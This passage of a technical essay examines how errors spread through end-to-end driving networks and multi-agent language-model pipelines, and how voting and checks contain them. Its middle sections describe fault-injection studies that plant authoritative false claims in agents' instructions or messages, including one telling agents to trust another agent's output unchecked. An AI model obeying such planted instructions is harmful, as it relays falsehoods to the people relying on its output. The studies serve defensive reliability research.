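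This doesn't show that end-to-end driving has reached a ceiling. The network copied human drivers, who rarely demonstrate how to return to a lane after drifting out of it. Naumann and colleagues suggest adding examples of such recoveries, training in a closed loop, or giving the network extra tasks that improve its understanding of the scene, which would make it more like UniAD. According to Wang and colleagues at Bosch, researchers at Waymo found that, within the same family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as data and computing power grew.

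### What each design makes easier

Stanley, the Stanford car that won a driverless race across the Mojave Desert in 2005, had about thirty software modules. The main disadvantage of such a design, as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) explains, is that later modules can't retrieve information an interface leaves out, such as the lane markings in Ng's example. In a jointly trained system, that information can reach later modules if it improves the plan.

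Joint training can also make modules better at avoiding the errors that affect the car's path. Li and Yang's planner-based score distinguished a misplaced car at the edge of the lane from one well beside it, but engineers had to calculate that score and then train the detector on it. UniAD's planning loss does something similar without a separate score, because only an error that affects the path adds to it. Since the modules train together, none keeps correcting for a fault that another no longer has. But a team can't safely replace one module on its own, so it has to retrain the modules together and test the whole car again.

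Separate modules are easier to test and constrain. According to the 2020 survey, clear intermediate results and fixed rules make such a system predictable within the conditions it was built for. Separate modules can also provide real redundancy, which a second output from the same network may not.

UniAD produces readable lists of objects and maps, but its plan need not depend on them. With Toyota's separate blocks, an engineer who finds a pedestrian missing from the object list has probably found the fault. In UniAD, the planner might still have reacted to that pedestrian through the grid, or might have ignored one who was on the list. This extra route through the grid lets UniAD recover from a tracking error, but it also makes the list a less reliable explanation of what the car did.

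Engineers can still insert errors between UniAD's modules. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes adding noise to the input of each of UniAD's five modules during training to make the system more robust. But because those inputs have no fixed meaning, it's hard to tell whether the noise represents an error that could happen on a road.

### What Tesla, Waymo and GM have chosen

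Tesla has gone furthest towards a single network. Its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers in early 2024, described one end-to-end network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. UniAD drew on an earlier Tesla network for predicting occupied space, according to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia*.

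Official investigations reveal little about how Tesla's network fails. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. The conditions suggest a visibility problem, but they don't show whether the cameras failed to record the hazard, the network failed to represent it, or the planned path was wrong even though the network represented the hazard well.

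In December 2025, Waymo described an intermediate design in which the parts of the model exchange learned lists of numbers and training error can pass through the whole model. The model also produces a structured description of objects and roads, which Waymo uses to check driving decisions. That description doesn't settle Koopman's question of whether end-to-end learning contributed to the fleet's repeated failures.

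General Motors, which owned Cruise, calls its design "compound AI". In the company article *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026) argues that modular systems are easier to validate but adapt poorly to new places, while pure end-to-end systems adapt well but need a lot of data and are hard to explain. In GM's design, the whole system shares a set of encoders, and decoders turn their output into readable tracks and maps. The part that generates the path receives both these readable results and the underlying numbers. Guardrails then check the path against physics, the drivable space and safety margins.

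Agarwal gives no test results, so the article shows what GM intends, not how well the system works. The guardrails may also have a weakness, because he says they can use the readable tracks, which come from the same encoders as the path. If the encoders miss a pedestrian, the path may go through her and the guardrails may not reject it. Cruise's post-collision fallback had the same weakness, because it relied on the tracking that had already failed. A guardrail based on physics can still reject an impossibly sharp turn, but not a smooth path through an undetected pedestrian.

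### Where the weak point goes

Joint training removes one weak point, the hand-made interface that throws away information or keeps a module adapted to old errors. But UniAD is still mostly a chain, and every module in it depends on the same grid. Hu and colleagues note that unusual scenes affected all the modules. In one, a large trailer with a white container filled the road, and the tracking module got the trailer's size wrong.

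*PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) went further and removed the chain of modules. Its perception, prediction and planning modules train side by side and share information only through the grid. Engineers can switch some of them off while the car is driving, which helps make the system nearly three times as fast. A tracking error can no longer spread to the planner, because the planner doesn't receive the tracker's output. But all the modules still need the grid, so an error in the shared encoder that produces it can cause errors in all of them at once.

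A single point of failure can also become harder to find. An engineer who looked only at VAD's open-loop scores would not have discovered that its plans hardly depended on the cameras. Li and colleagues discovered this by blanking the images, and a closed-loop test would probably have exposed it too. Joint training let the network rely on whichever input gave the best score, though it did not cause the flaw in the open-loop test, and no interface forced the planner to use what the cameras detected.

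The remedy for a weak point in the shared encoder is the same as for one in a separate detector. The car needs a second way to trigger the brakes, such as a separate radar, that doesn't use the encoder's output.

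## Pipelines of language-model agents

The parts of a system built from language models usually communicate in ordinary text, unlike UniAD's modules, which pass each other lists of numbers that nobody can read. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools, such as a search engine. A planner agent splits the user's request into sub-tasks, worker agents carry them out, and a checker agent reviews the result. The same model often plays every role, with only the instructions changed.

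An agent can write anything in its message to the next agent, whereas a driving module can send only what its interface allows, such as a class from a fixed list, and a simple program can reject a message with a missing field. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that failures among agents rarely appear as crashes, because an invented fact or a misread instruction can pass from one agent to the next without triggering an error message. Text has an advantage over a hard label, since an agent can add that a figure is uncertain and where it came from, but nothing requires it to, and the next agent may drop the caveat when it summarises.

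An obvious error can be safer than a subtle one. If an agent leaves a bracket out of a database query, the database rejects the query and the agent can try again. If the agent sends a valid query for the wrong year, it gets the wrong figure with no warning. A practitioner surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) described many failures as output that "looks correct but is logically wrong".

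### One wrong figure

Suppose a company uses a team of agents to assess whether it should open a factory in a certain country. The planning agent has a search agent look up the price of electricity. The search agent finds a web page that lists 12 pence per kilowatt-hour for industrial customers and 21 pence for households, but it copies the household price. It returns "Electricity costs 21p per kWh" with a link.

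The search agent gives the price of electricity as 21p per kilowatt-hour instead of 12p. An analyst agent multiplies this by the 5 million kilowatt-hours the factory would use each year and gets £1,050,000 instead of £600,000. A writer agent puts the total in the summary and recommends against the site. The checker confirms that the multiplication is right, that the recommendation follows from the costs, and that the report cites a source. Only the search agent has made a mistake, but the report gives the wrong advice.

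*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes an error as gaining authority each time an agent relays it. The analyst has only one source for the price, the search agent, while the checker receives a total that appears in a calculation, a table and a conclusion, all based on the same misread line.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an example from a sequential pipeline of agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. The later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

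### Hiding the original problem and showing it again

*Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests when later agents can recover from an early mistake. Re-derivability here means the share of the information an agent needs that it can work out again from the original problem.

Bu and colleagues' pipeline solves arithmetic word problems in four stages. The first agent extracts the facts, the second sets up the calculation, the third computes it, and the fourth formats the answer. In the strict version, each agent after the first receives only the message from the agent before it. The researchers corrupted the first agent's message on every problem by inserting a false intermediate step and a line stating a wrong answer.

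They used the same 120 problems with four models that anyone can download: Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. These are small models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and they ran with extended reasoning switched off. In some runs, one or more of the three later agents could also read the original problem. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Model | Problem hidden, no fault | Problem hidden, fault | Problem shown to all three, no fault | Problem shown to all three, fault |
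|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 80.8% | 57.5% |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 82.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

Bu and colleagues measure recovery by

retention = accuracy with the fault ÷ accuracy without it

When the later agents could read the problem, retention rose from 0.23 to 0.71 for Phi-4, from 0.37 to 0.69 for Qwen3-14B, and from 0.29 to 0.71 for Qwen3-8B. Llama solved so few problems in the strict pipeline that the fault had no detectable effect, so its results provide little evidence about recovery.

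Most of the gain came from showing the problem to the agent that received the corrupted message. With Qwen3-14B, this raised accuracy under the fault from 20.8% to 53.3%. It added about 60 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to a pipeline that used about 918 per problem. Showing the problem to a second agent raised accuracy from 53.3% to 60.0% with the fault and from 70.0% to 86.7% without it. Bu and colleagues conclude that showing the problem to further agents gains nothing, but this is true only of retention, which fell because accuracy rose faster without the fault than with it.

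To test whether the extra text helped because of its content, Bu and colleagues replaced words of the problem with blanks. With every word blanked, Qwen3-14B's accuracy under the fault was 22% of what the pipeline achieved with the full problem and no fault. The figure rose steadily as more words became visible, reaching 69% with all of them. The other models followed much the same pattern, so the agents evidently needed the information in the problem.

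Giving each agent all the earlier messages didn't have the same effect. The first message in that history is the corrupted one, so a longer history only repeats the fault. Adding the original problem to the history still raised accuracy under the fault for all four models.

An inspector, an extra agent that looks for mistakes, also needed to see the problem. When the fault was present, pipelines whose inspector could read the problem scored 36 to 61 percentage points higher than those whose inspector couldn't. With the two Qwen models, an inspector that couldn't read the problem did not change the result on any item. In pipelines with no fault, such an inspector lowered accuracy by 19 points with Phi-4 and 13 with Llama. An inspector without independent information can therefore be worse than no inspector.

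### How far the claim holds

These results support the claim that recovery depends on whether the pipeline can work out the lost information again, but showing the problem also helps a pipeline without a fault. For Qwen3-14B, showing the problem raised accuracy by 39 points with the fault and by 30 without it, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance. For Phi-4, it raised accuracy by 39 points with the fault and not at all without it, so the whole gain came from recovery. In a three-stage version of the pipeline, the gain was clearly larger with the fault for all four models.

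Later agents may also ignore the earlier work and solve the problem from the beginning. To test this, Bu and colleagues let the later agents read the problem but replaced the corrupted message with filler of the same length. Phi-4 scored 24 points higher with the filler, so the corrupted message had still been misleading it. Qwen3-14B scored 19 points lower, so the corrupted message apparently contained something useful.

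In these tests, the original problem contained everything needed for the right answer. But the user's question for the factory report doesn't mention the price of electricity, so rereading it would give a checker no reason to doubt 21 pence. The checker would have to open the web page or search again. The experiment suggests that later agents should have access to the source of the information, which is not always the user's request. Bu and colleagues have not tested tasks that involve searching, or tasks whose answers nobody can check.

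The experiment also tested only one kind of fault at one point in the pipeline. The strict version is harsher than common practice, because popular frameworks such as AutoGen usually pass on more than the previous message. Bu and colleagues chose their statistical tests only after seeing the main accuracy figures, though the differences are large enough that this probably matters little.

### Whether the task needed a pipeline

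Bu and colleagues also gave each problem to a single model in one call. When no stage had a fault, the strict four-stage pipeline scored lower than the single call by 27 points with Qwen3-14B, 12.5 points with Qwen3-8B and 32 points with Llama. With Phi-4, it scored 6 points higher, which could be chance. The three-stage pipeline did about as well as the single call. Dividing these problems among agents therefore added a risk that errors would spread, without reliably improving accuracy.

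Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, made a similar comparison with more capable models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet (the paper names both version 3.5 and version 4). A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves the question with the planner's answer in view, and a critic revises the result. In the simple version, each agent just passes on its answer. In the structured version, a program also validates each output and passes it on in a fixed format. These are the results when one model played all three roles:

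| Questions | Model | One model alone | Simple pipeline | Structured pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (AGIEval) | Gemini | 92.4% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| | Claude | 58.2% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| | GPT-4o | 43.7% | 57.4% | 77.2% |
| Programming (PythonIO) | Gemini | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| | Claude | 53.5% | 61.4% | 97.6% |
| | GPT-4o | 69.3% | 73.2% | 89.0% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | Gemini | 84.5% | 81.3% | 85.2% |
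| | Claude | 79.5% | 79.6% | 79.5% |
| | GPT-4o | 67.5% | 71.5% | 71.4% |

Gemini, the strongest of the three, gained at most about one point from the pipeline. The others sometimes gained a great deal, but much of that gain may not have come from dividing the task. The planner receives only the question, just as a single model does, yet Claude answered 96% of the programming questions correctly as planner and 53.5% alone. This improvement came before a second agent acted, perhaps because the planner's prompt produced better answers or answers that were easier to score. GPT-4o's result on the exam questions is better evidence that the later stages help. It answered about 60% correctly as planner, and its structured pipeline reached 77%.

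Barrak also counted how often an agent repaired a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. As executor, Claude repaired an answer in 10.0% of cases and Gemini in 1.3%, which Barrak takes as a sign that Gemini is a weak corrector. But Gemini had fewer mistakes to repair, because as executor it followed only Claude or itself, while Claude sometimes followed GPT-4o, whose plans were wrong most often. As critic, Claude repaired answers in 3.0% of cases and spoiled them in 1.9%, which cancelled most of the benefit.

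The structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model. A team might still need one when the work requires different tools, or when no single agent should have access to everything. A short multiple-choice question has neither requirement, so these comparisons are weak evidence about long projects.

### Chains, hubs and groups

Agents can also work in a star or a mesh instead of a line. In a star, a central agent, or hub, hands out tasks and collects the results. In a mesh, all the agents read a shared conversation. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, compared these patterns in six frameworks with three or four agents each. They put a false notice about a change of data source into one agent's instructions, then counted how many agents came to rely on it.

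In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In the sixth, a chain built with LangChain, 89% of the agents did. The notice moved down the chains one agent at a time. In the stars, it reached all the workers soon after the hub accepted it, and in the meshes it reached nearly every agent within three steps. Some teams included a reviewer, but the reviewer did not reliably stop the notice from spreading.

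The starting point mattered most in the two star frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph. A notice that began at the hub reached 100% of the agents in both, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached an average of 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A hub is therefore a single point of failure for the facts that pass through it, although it can also stop a worker's mistake from reaching the other agents.

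Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the error at step t. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β sⱼ(t))]

where β is the chance that one message from an agent with the error passes it on, δ is the chance that an agent drops the error, and the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. In a test mesh of five agents, the best fit for β was 0.37. An agent that reads one message with the error then has a 37% chance of adopting it, but an agent that reads four has a chance of

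1 − 0.63⁴ ≈ 84%

The model treats the four messages as independent, as if they came from separate sources, although all of them repeat one original mistake.

Xie and colleagues derive from this formula that an error should grow at first if β × ρ(A) > δ, where the spectral radius ρ(A) measures how strongly the network of connections A multiplies a circulating signal. For five agents, ρ(A) is 4 in a full mesh and 2 in a two-way star. In a one-way chain it is 0, because nothing circulates, so the rule predicts no growth. Yet in their own test chain, 92% of the agents ended up with the planted text. The rule is unsuitable for the simplest pipelines because an error has to travel down a chain only once to spoil the final answer.

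The near-total spread is also partly a result of the method, because an agent has good reason to believe its own instructions and should give less weight to another agent's message. When Xie and colleagues instead put a plainly worded false claim in an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final result, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. When the claim sounded authoritative, it reached the final result in at least 85% of runs in every framework except CrewAI. The search agent's tidy sentence with a link probably falls between the plain and authoritative claims.

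Jia and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about loops. They inserted 15 types of fault into three systems, including invented facts, lost memory, ambiguous roles and repeated messages. Designs in which agents return to earlier work neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made one-way pipelines collapse. Both results can be right, because a loop repeats an error but also gives agents further chances to correct it. Each pass adds new evidence if one step in the loop runs the code and reports a failed test, but more passes may just reinforce the error if the agents only reread one another's messages. Jia and colleagues suggest that recovery comes from a shared pool of messages but, according to Bu and colleagues, did not test this explanation. Bu and colleagues intended their own experiment to test it, and their results suggest that recovery comes from access to the original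 problem rather than to the earlier messages.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) compared groups of language-model agents with groups of traditional agents when some members were faulty. It found that the language-model groups were more reliable across several patterns of connection between agents.

### Which checks stop the spread

Xie and colleagues built a check that sits between the agents and splits each message into single claims. It compares every claim with a record of confirmed ones, lets through those that follow from the record, and sends back those that contradict it. It either forwards the remaining claims with a warning or looks them up. The fast setting looks up none, the balanced setting looks up only those from influential agents such as hubs, and the strict setting looks up all.

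The table gives averages over three frameworks, with planted claims that were sometimes plain and sometimes persuasive:

| Check | Runs without the false claim in the final result | Runs that also gave a usable result | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim by claim, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim by claim, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
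| Claim by claim, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Order in which agents act | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The check on whole messages replaced a suspect message with a placeholder, which probably removed useful work along with the false claim. Its 79% is less impressive given how few runs still produced something usable. Checking single claims lets an agent correct one sentence and keep the rest. The balanced setting gave nearly the same protection as the strict one and used about half the tokens.

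Detecting false claims without blocking them did little to keep them out of the final results. When Xie and colleagues left the screening on but removed the step that blocks false claims, 3.1% of final results were free of the claim, compared with 2.2% with no check.

Self-review did much better on plain claims than its average suggests, keeping them out of the final result in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the framework. It stopped persuasive claims in fewer than 20% of runs. The claim-by-claim check could compare uncertain claims against a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built, but a deployed system may not have one. Without a source for industrial electricity prices, even the strict setting could only mark the 21 pence figure as unverified.

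### What the MAST catalogue can show

Planted errors show what a particular fault does, but not which faults occur in normal use. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected more than 1,600 traces (records of complete runs) from seven frameworks. They studied 150 closely to build MAST, a catalogue of 14 kinds of failure. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model then labelled the full collection.

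MAST has three categories. According to *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), system design issues include agents that depart from their role and systems with no rule for when to stop. Misalignment between agents includes ignoring another agent's message or drifting from the task. Verification failures are missing or incorrect checks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the three categories' shares as 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, respectively, but these figures are for an earlier set of just over 200 traces.

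These shares describe what went wrong in the traces but don't establish what caused the final failure. In the factory example, a reader could accurately label the checker's approval a verification failure, but a better checker might still have missed the error if it had no access to the web page. To find out, an engineer would have to rerun the task with only that step changed, as Nushi and colleagues did with image captions. Perfect checking might also prevent many more failures than verification's 21.3% share, because a good check can catch errors that begin in the other two categories.

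MAST's categories also depend on which failures its designers collected. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) drew on problems developers had reported on GitHub. Of 50 reports sampled at random, 39 did not fit any MAST category. This doesn't make MAST wrong, because the reports include problems with building and maintaining systems, whereas MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

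Looking only at failed runs also misses errors that agents overcome. *MASIF* (2026) tracked what happened to errors in individual steps. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and found a way around it in another 14.3%. A coordinating agent stepped in for 9.8%, and another worker compensated for only 1.4%. Most deliberate recovery therefore happened before the error reached another agent. The most common error was failed tool use. An agent often gets a message when a tool fails, but the search agent got none about the household price.

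### Finding the agent responsible

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts examine 220 failed runs and name the responsible agent and the decisive step. The runs came from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under a coordinator, and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. For SWE-Agent, the experts assigned blame to functions such as planning or editing. They attributed 18% to 29% of the failures, depending on the system, to planners and coordinators, and about half to agents that searched the web, edited code or otherwise acted on the outside world.

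These shares depend on how Chen and colleagues define responsibility. They define the decisive step as the earliest one after which failure is inevitable. If a checker should have caught an invented fact and did not, they blame the checker, because the system could have recovered until then. Barrak blames the earliest stage whose mistake nobody repaired. In the factory example, Chen and colleagues would blame the checker if its job included verifying figures, while Barrak would blame the search agent. Neither rule is wrong, but an engineer who used Barrak's might improve the search agent and leave the checker unchanged.

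Chen and colleagues then tested whether language models could automatically identify the agent and step that caused a failure. The best method that worked from a complete record identified the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. Runs in the two multi-agent systems averaged 20 to 29 model calls, so the method was far better than guessing at finding the step, but it was still wrong more than two-thirds of the time. When the method could also rerun parts of the task with changes, its accuracy on the step rose to 33.3%.

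The record has to include both what each agent received and what it wrote. Given only the agents' outputs, the best method identified the faulty step in 17% of failures. An engineer who sees the analyst's total of £1,050,000 but not the message it received can't tell whether the analyst misread the price or copied it correctly.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. The automatic method identified the decisive step in 8% of cases when that step came in the first third of the run, and in 52% when it came in the last third. The experts didn't always agree, particularly on the exact step, so some of the method's answers that were counted as errors may be defensible. *Aegis* avoids this uncertainty by inserting errors into successful runs, which gave 9,533 runs in which the source of the failure is known. But inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

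### Whether stronger models narrow the problem

Stronger models make fewer mistakes to pass on. In Barrak's tests, Gemini as planner got 7% of the exam questions wrong, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. But models that make fewer mistakes don't necessarily recover better from them. In Bu and colleagues' strict pipeline, Phi-4 was the most accurate of the four models without the fault, but it lost the largest share of its accuracy when the fault was present.

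Jia and colleagues also found that stronger models did not make every kind of system more robust. Stronger models reasoned better about meaning but were more vulnerable to faulty instructions, because they followed instructions more strictly. One inserted fault was an instruction to accept everything a certain agent wrote as true, and a model that obeys it will stop checking that agent's work.

None of the models named in these experiments came out in 2026, so the error rates may be out of date. Better models would probably confuse household and industrial prices less often. If the search agent still makes this mistake, a stronger checker with better information about typical prices might flag 21 pence as high for industrial electricity. If the wrong figure were plausible, the checker would need access to the web page to detect the error.

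## A million-step task solved by voting on every step

In Bu and colleagues' experiment, dividing arithmetic problems among four agents often made the answers worse. But the strongest evidence that finer division can make a system more reliable comes from a puzzle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that made more than a million moves in a row without a mistake. It had separate agents vote on each move.

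### One move at a time

The puzzle is Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. When asked for the whole solution at once, the leading models of 2025 usually managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and almost always failed with more. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that failures on a 10-disk version fit a build-up of small random errors rather than a collapse of reasoning, and voting can remove random errors.

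Each MAKER agent receives the rules, the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The agent returns its move and the resulting position, and a program passes the winning position to the next agent. Agents never receive any moves before the previous one. Hiding the original problem made Bu and colleagues' pipeline fragile, but here the position and the previous move contain everything the next agent needs.

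For each step, MAKER collects answers until one leads every other by k votes. It discards, rather than repairs, any answer that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging because such answers were often a sign of confusion. In one long answer, an agent treated a disk underneath another as free to move. It found three legal moves when the strategy should have left only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

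The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. It made an error on about 1 step in 1,000, and this rate did not rise noticeably with the number of disks. Meyerson and colleagues set k to 3, so the run needed at least 3.1 million answers. A reasoning model, o3-mini, made fewer errors, but the researchers estimated that gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered.

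A few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it because the right answer to every step is known, which let them measure how errors build up over a very long task.

### The mathematics of the vote

Let p be the probability that one answer is right, and suppose that all wrong answers to a step agree with each other. The vote is then a race between two candidates. A race that the right answer wins contains some number n of wrong votes and n + k right ones, so its probability is

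p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n

Swapping every right vote for a wrong one gives a race that the wrong answer wins, with probability

p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k)

The first is (p ÷ (1 − p))^k times the second, whatever n is. Every winning race has such a mirror image, so these are also the odds that the vote as a whole picks the right answer. The probability of getting one step right is therefore

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

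and the probability of getting all s steps right is

(1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)^(−s)

For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives:

| Lead required (k) | One answer right 99% of the time | One answer right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | Practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | Over 99.99% |

When p is 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong step about 99 times rarer, while the number of answers needed per step rises only from about three to about four. A much longer task therefore needs only a slightly larger k.

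The formula assumes that p is above one half and the same for every step, and that votes are independent. These assumptions favour the system. The formula also assumes that all wrong answers agree, which understates the system's reliability because wrong answers that differ split their votes.

Dividing the task into single moves helps because agents can vote on each short answer. Without voting, the division would not have helped, since it creates a million places to fail. If each agent had to make 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about 1 answer in 23,000 would be entirely right, and the system would need a huge number of answers before enough of them matched. By the paper's cost formula, voting on 1,000-move blocks would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

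### Steps that many agents get wrong

Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the result rules out errors that nearly always repeat, but not errors that repeat one time in five.

In the full run, some errors repeated. If errors were independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. This happened much more often when Meyerson and colleagues allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Red-flagging removed some of these shared errors, which mattered more than its small effect on the average error rate. For harder cases, they suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models.

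Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The position listed the third peg's disks from bottom to top, starting with 14 and ending with 2. Many agents mistook 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Some then wrote 13 at the start of the list and others at the end, so the wrong votes were split between two answers. If the agents had voted only on the move, those votes would all have gone to the same wrong answer. MAKER's format check confirmed that all 20 disks were present, but not that they were in a legal order. Checking the order would have rejected both wrong answers without any vote.

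The right answer won that race, but a single harder step could have ruined the run. Suppose agents get one step right only 45% of the time and otherwise give the same wrong answer. With k at 3, the vote has a 35% chance of getting that step right, and a larger k lowers that chance. The whole run then has at most a 35% chance of succeeding, however reliable the other steps are. That step is a single point of failure, and a trial on 10,000 of the million steps, chosen at random, would have a 99% chance of missing it.

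### How far the result carries

MAKER's agents were given a strategy and did not have to work one out. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (finding one), and their main experiment tests only execution. Because all the agents share the supplied strategy, voting cannot detect a failure it causes. The strategy works only for an even number of disks. With 19 disks, agents that followed it perfectly would agree on every move and build the tower on the second peg instead of the third.

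In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to break up a multiplication problem. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is some evidence that voting can help with planning, but multiplication has one right answer, and the agents have all the information they need to find it.

A car has to act on incomplete information about a scene. No strategy determines its next movement, and several movements may be acceptable. It also can't wait for 18 votes. Running the same detector again on the same image usually adds nothing, because a detector without a random element returns the same list each time.

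Even a question with one right answer may be unsuitable for voting. In the factory example, a search agent copied the household price of electricity instead of the industrial one. If the layout of the web page causes that mistake 60% of the time, a vote with k at 3 will return the wrong price 77% of the time. The company would also trust that price more because several agents had agreed on it.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

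Software engineers tested the assumption of independent errors long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run together, and the majority decides. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986, tested whether such versions fail independently. (This is the same Nancy Leveson whose theory of accidents partly fits the Tempe crash.)

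Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 tests, each program went through a million more. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

Two or more programs failed the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Programs from different universities still shared faults. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one programmer, when testing whether three points lay on a line, checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees.

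One of Knight and Leveson's explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, so programs can fail together even if their programmers don't influence each other. Suppose two programs each fail on 0.1% of easy inputs and 10% of hard ones, 1% of inputs are hard, and the programs' failures are independent within each group. Each program fails on about 0.2% of all inputs, so multiplying the two rates predicts that both will fail on about 4 inputs in a million. In fact, both fail on about 101 in a million, almost all of them hard.

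Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support both parts of that conclusion. They gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected.

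Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 tests on average and a group of three failed 131, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed fewer than one of the million tests, so shared faults reduced the gain from several hundredfold to about threefold.

### Asking several language models

Language models also share mistakes when they judge work. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. They treated each vote as the result of a hidden score and measured the correlation between two voters' scores, from 0 for independent voters to 1 for identical ones. For repeated votes by the same model, the median correlation was 1.00,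 and taking the majority of three such votes hardly reduced the losses from wrong decisions. Open models from different families still had a correlation of about 0.6.

In their simplest model, where all voters are equally accurate, even an infinite number of votes leaves an error of

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

where ρ is the correlation and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. With p at 0.8 and ρ at 0.6, the error falls from 20% to about 14% and stays there. Independent votes would bring it to zero.

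These results don't contradict MAKER's. Resampling one model removes slips such as miscopying a list of disks, because the agent will probably copy the list correctly next time. But a model that has learned a common misconception will probably repeat it, so correcting it requires a source of information without the same misconception.

Three different models may still add little. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models were each right about 82% of the time, and their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. Combining them gained about 1 percentage point, whereas independence predicted about 9. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters three correlated ones are worth:

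3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

At a correlation of 0.6, three voters are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The same study found that letting agents debate made them more likely to be right or wrong together, so a team that wants independent votes should collect them before the agents debate.

### The Six Sigma Agent

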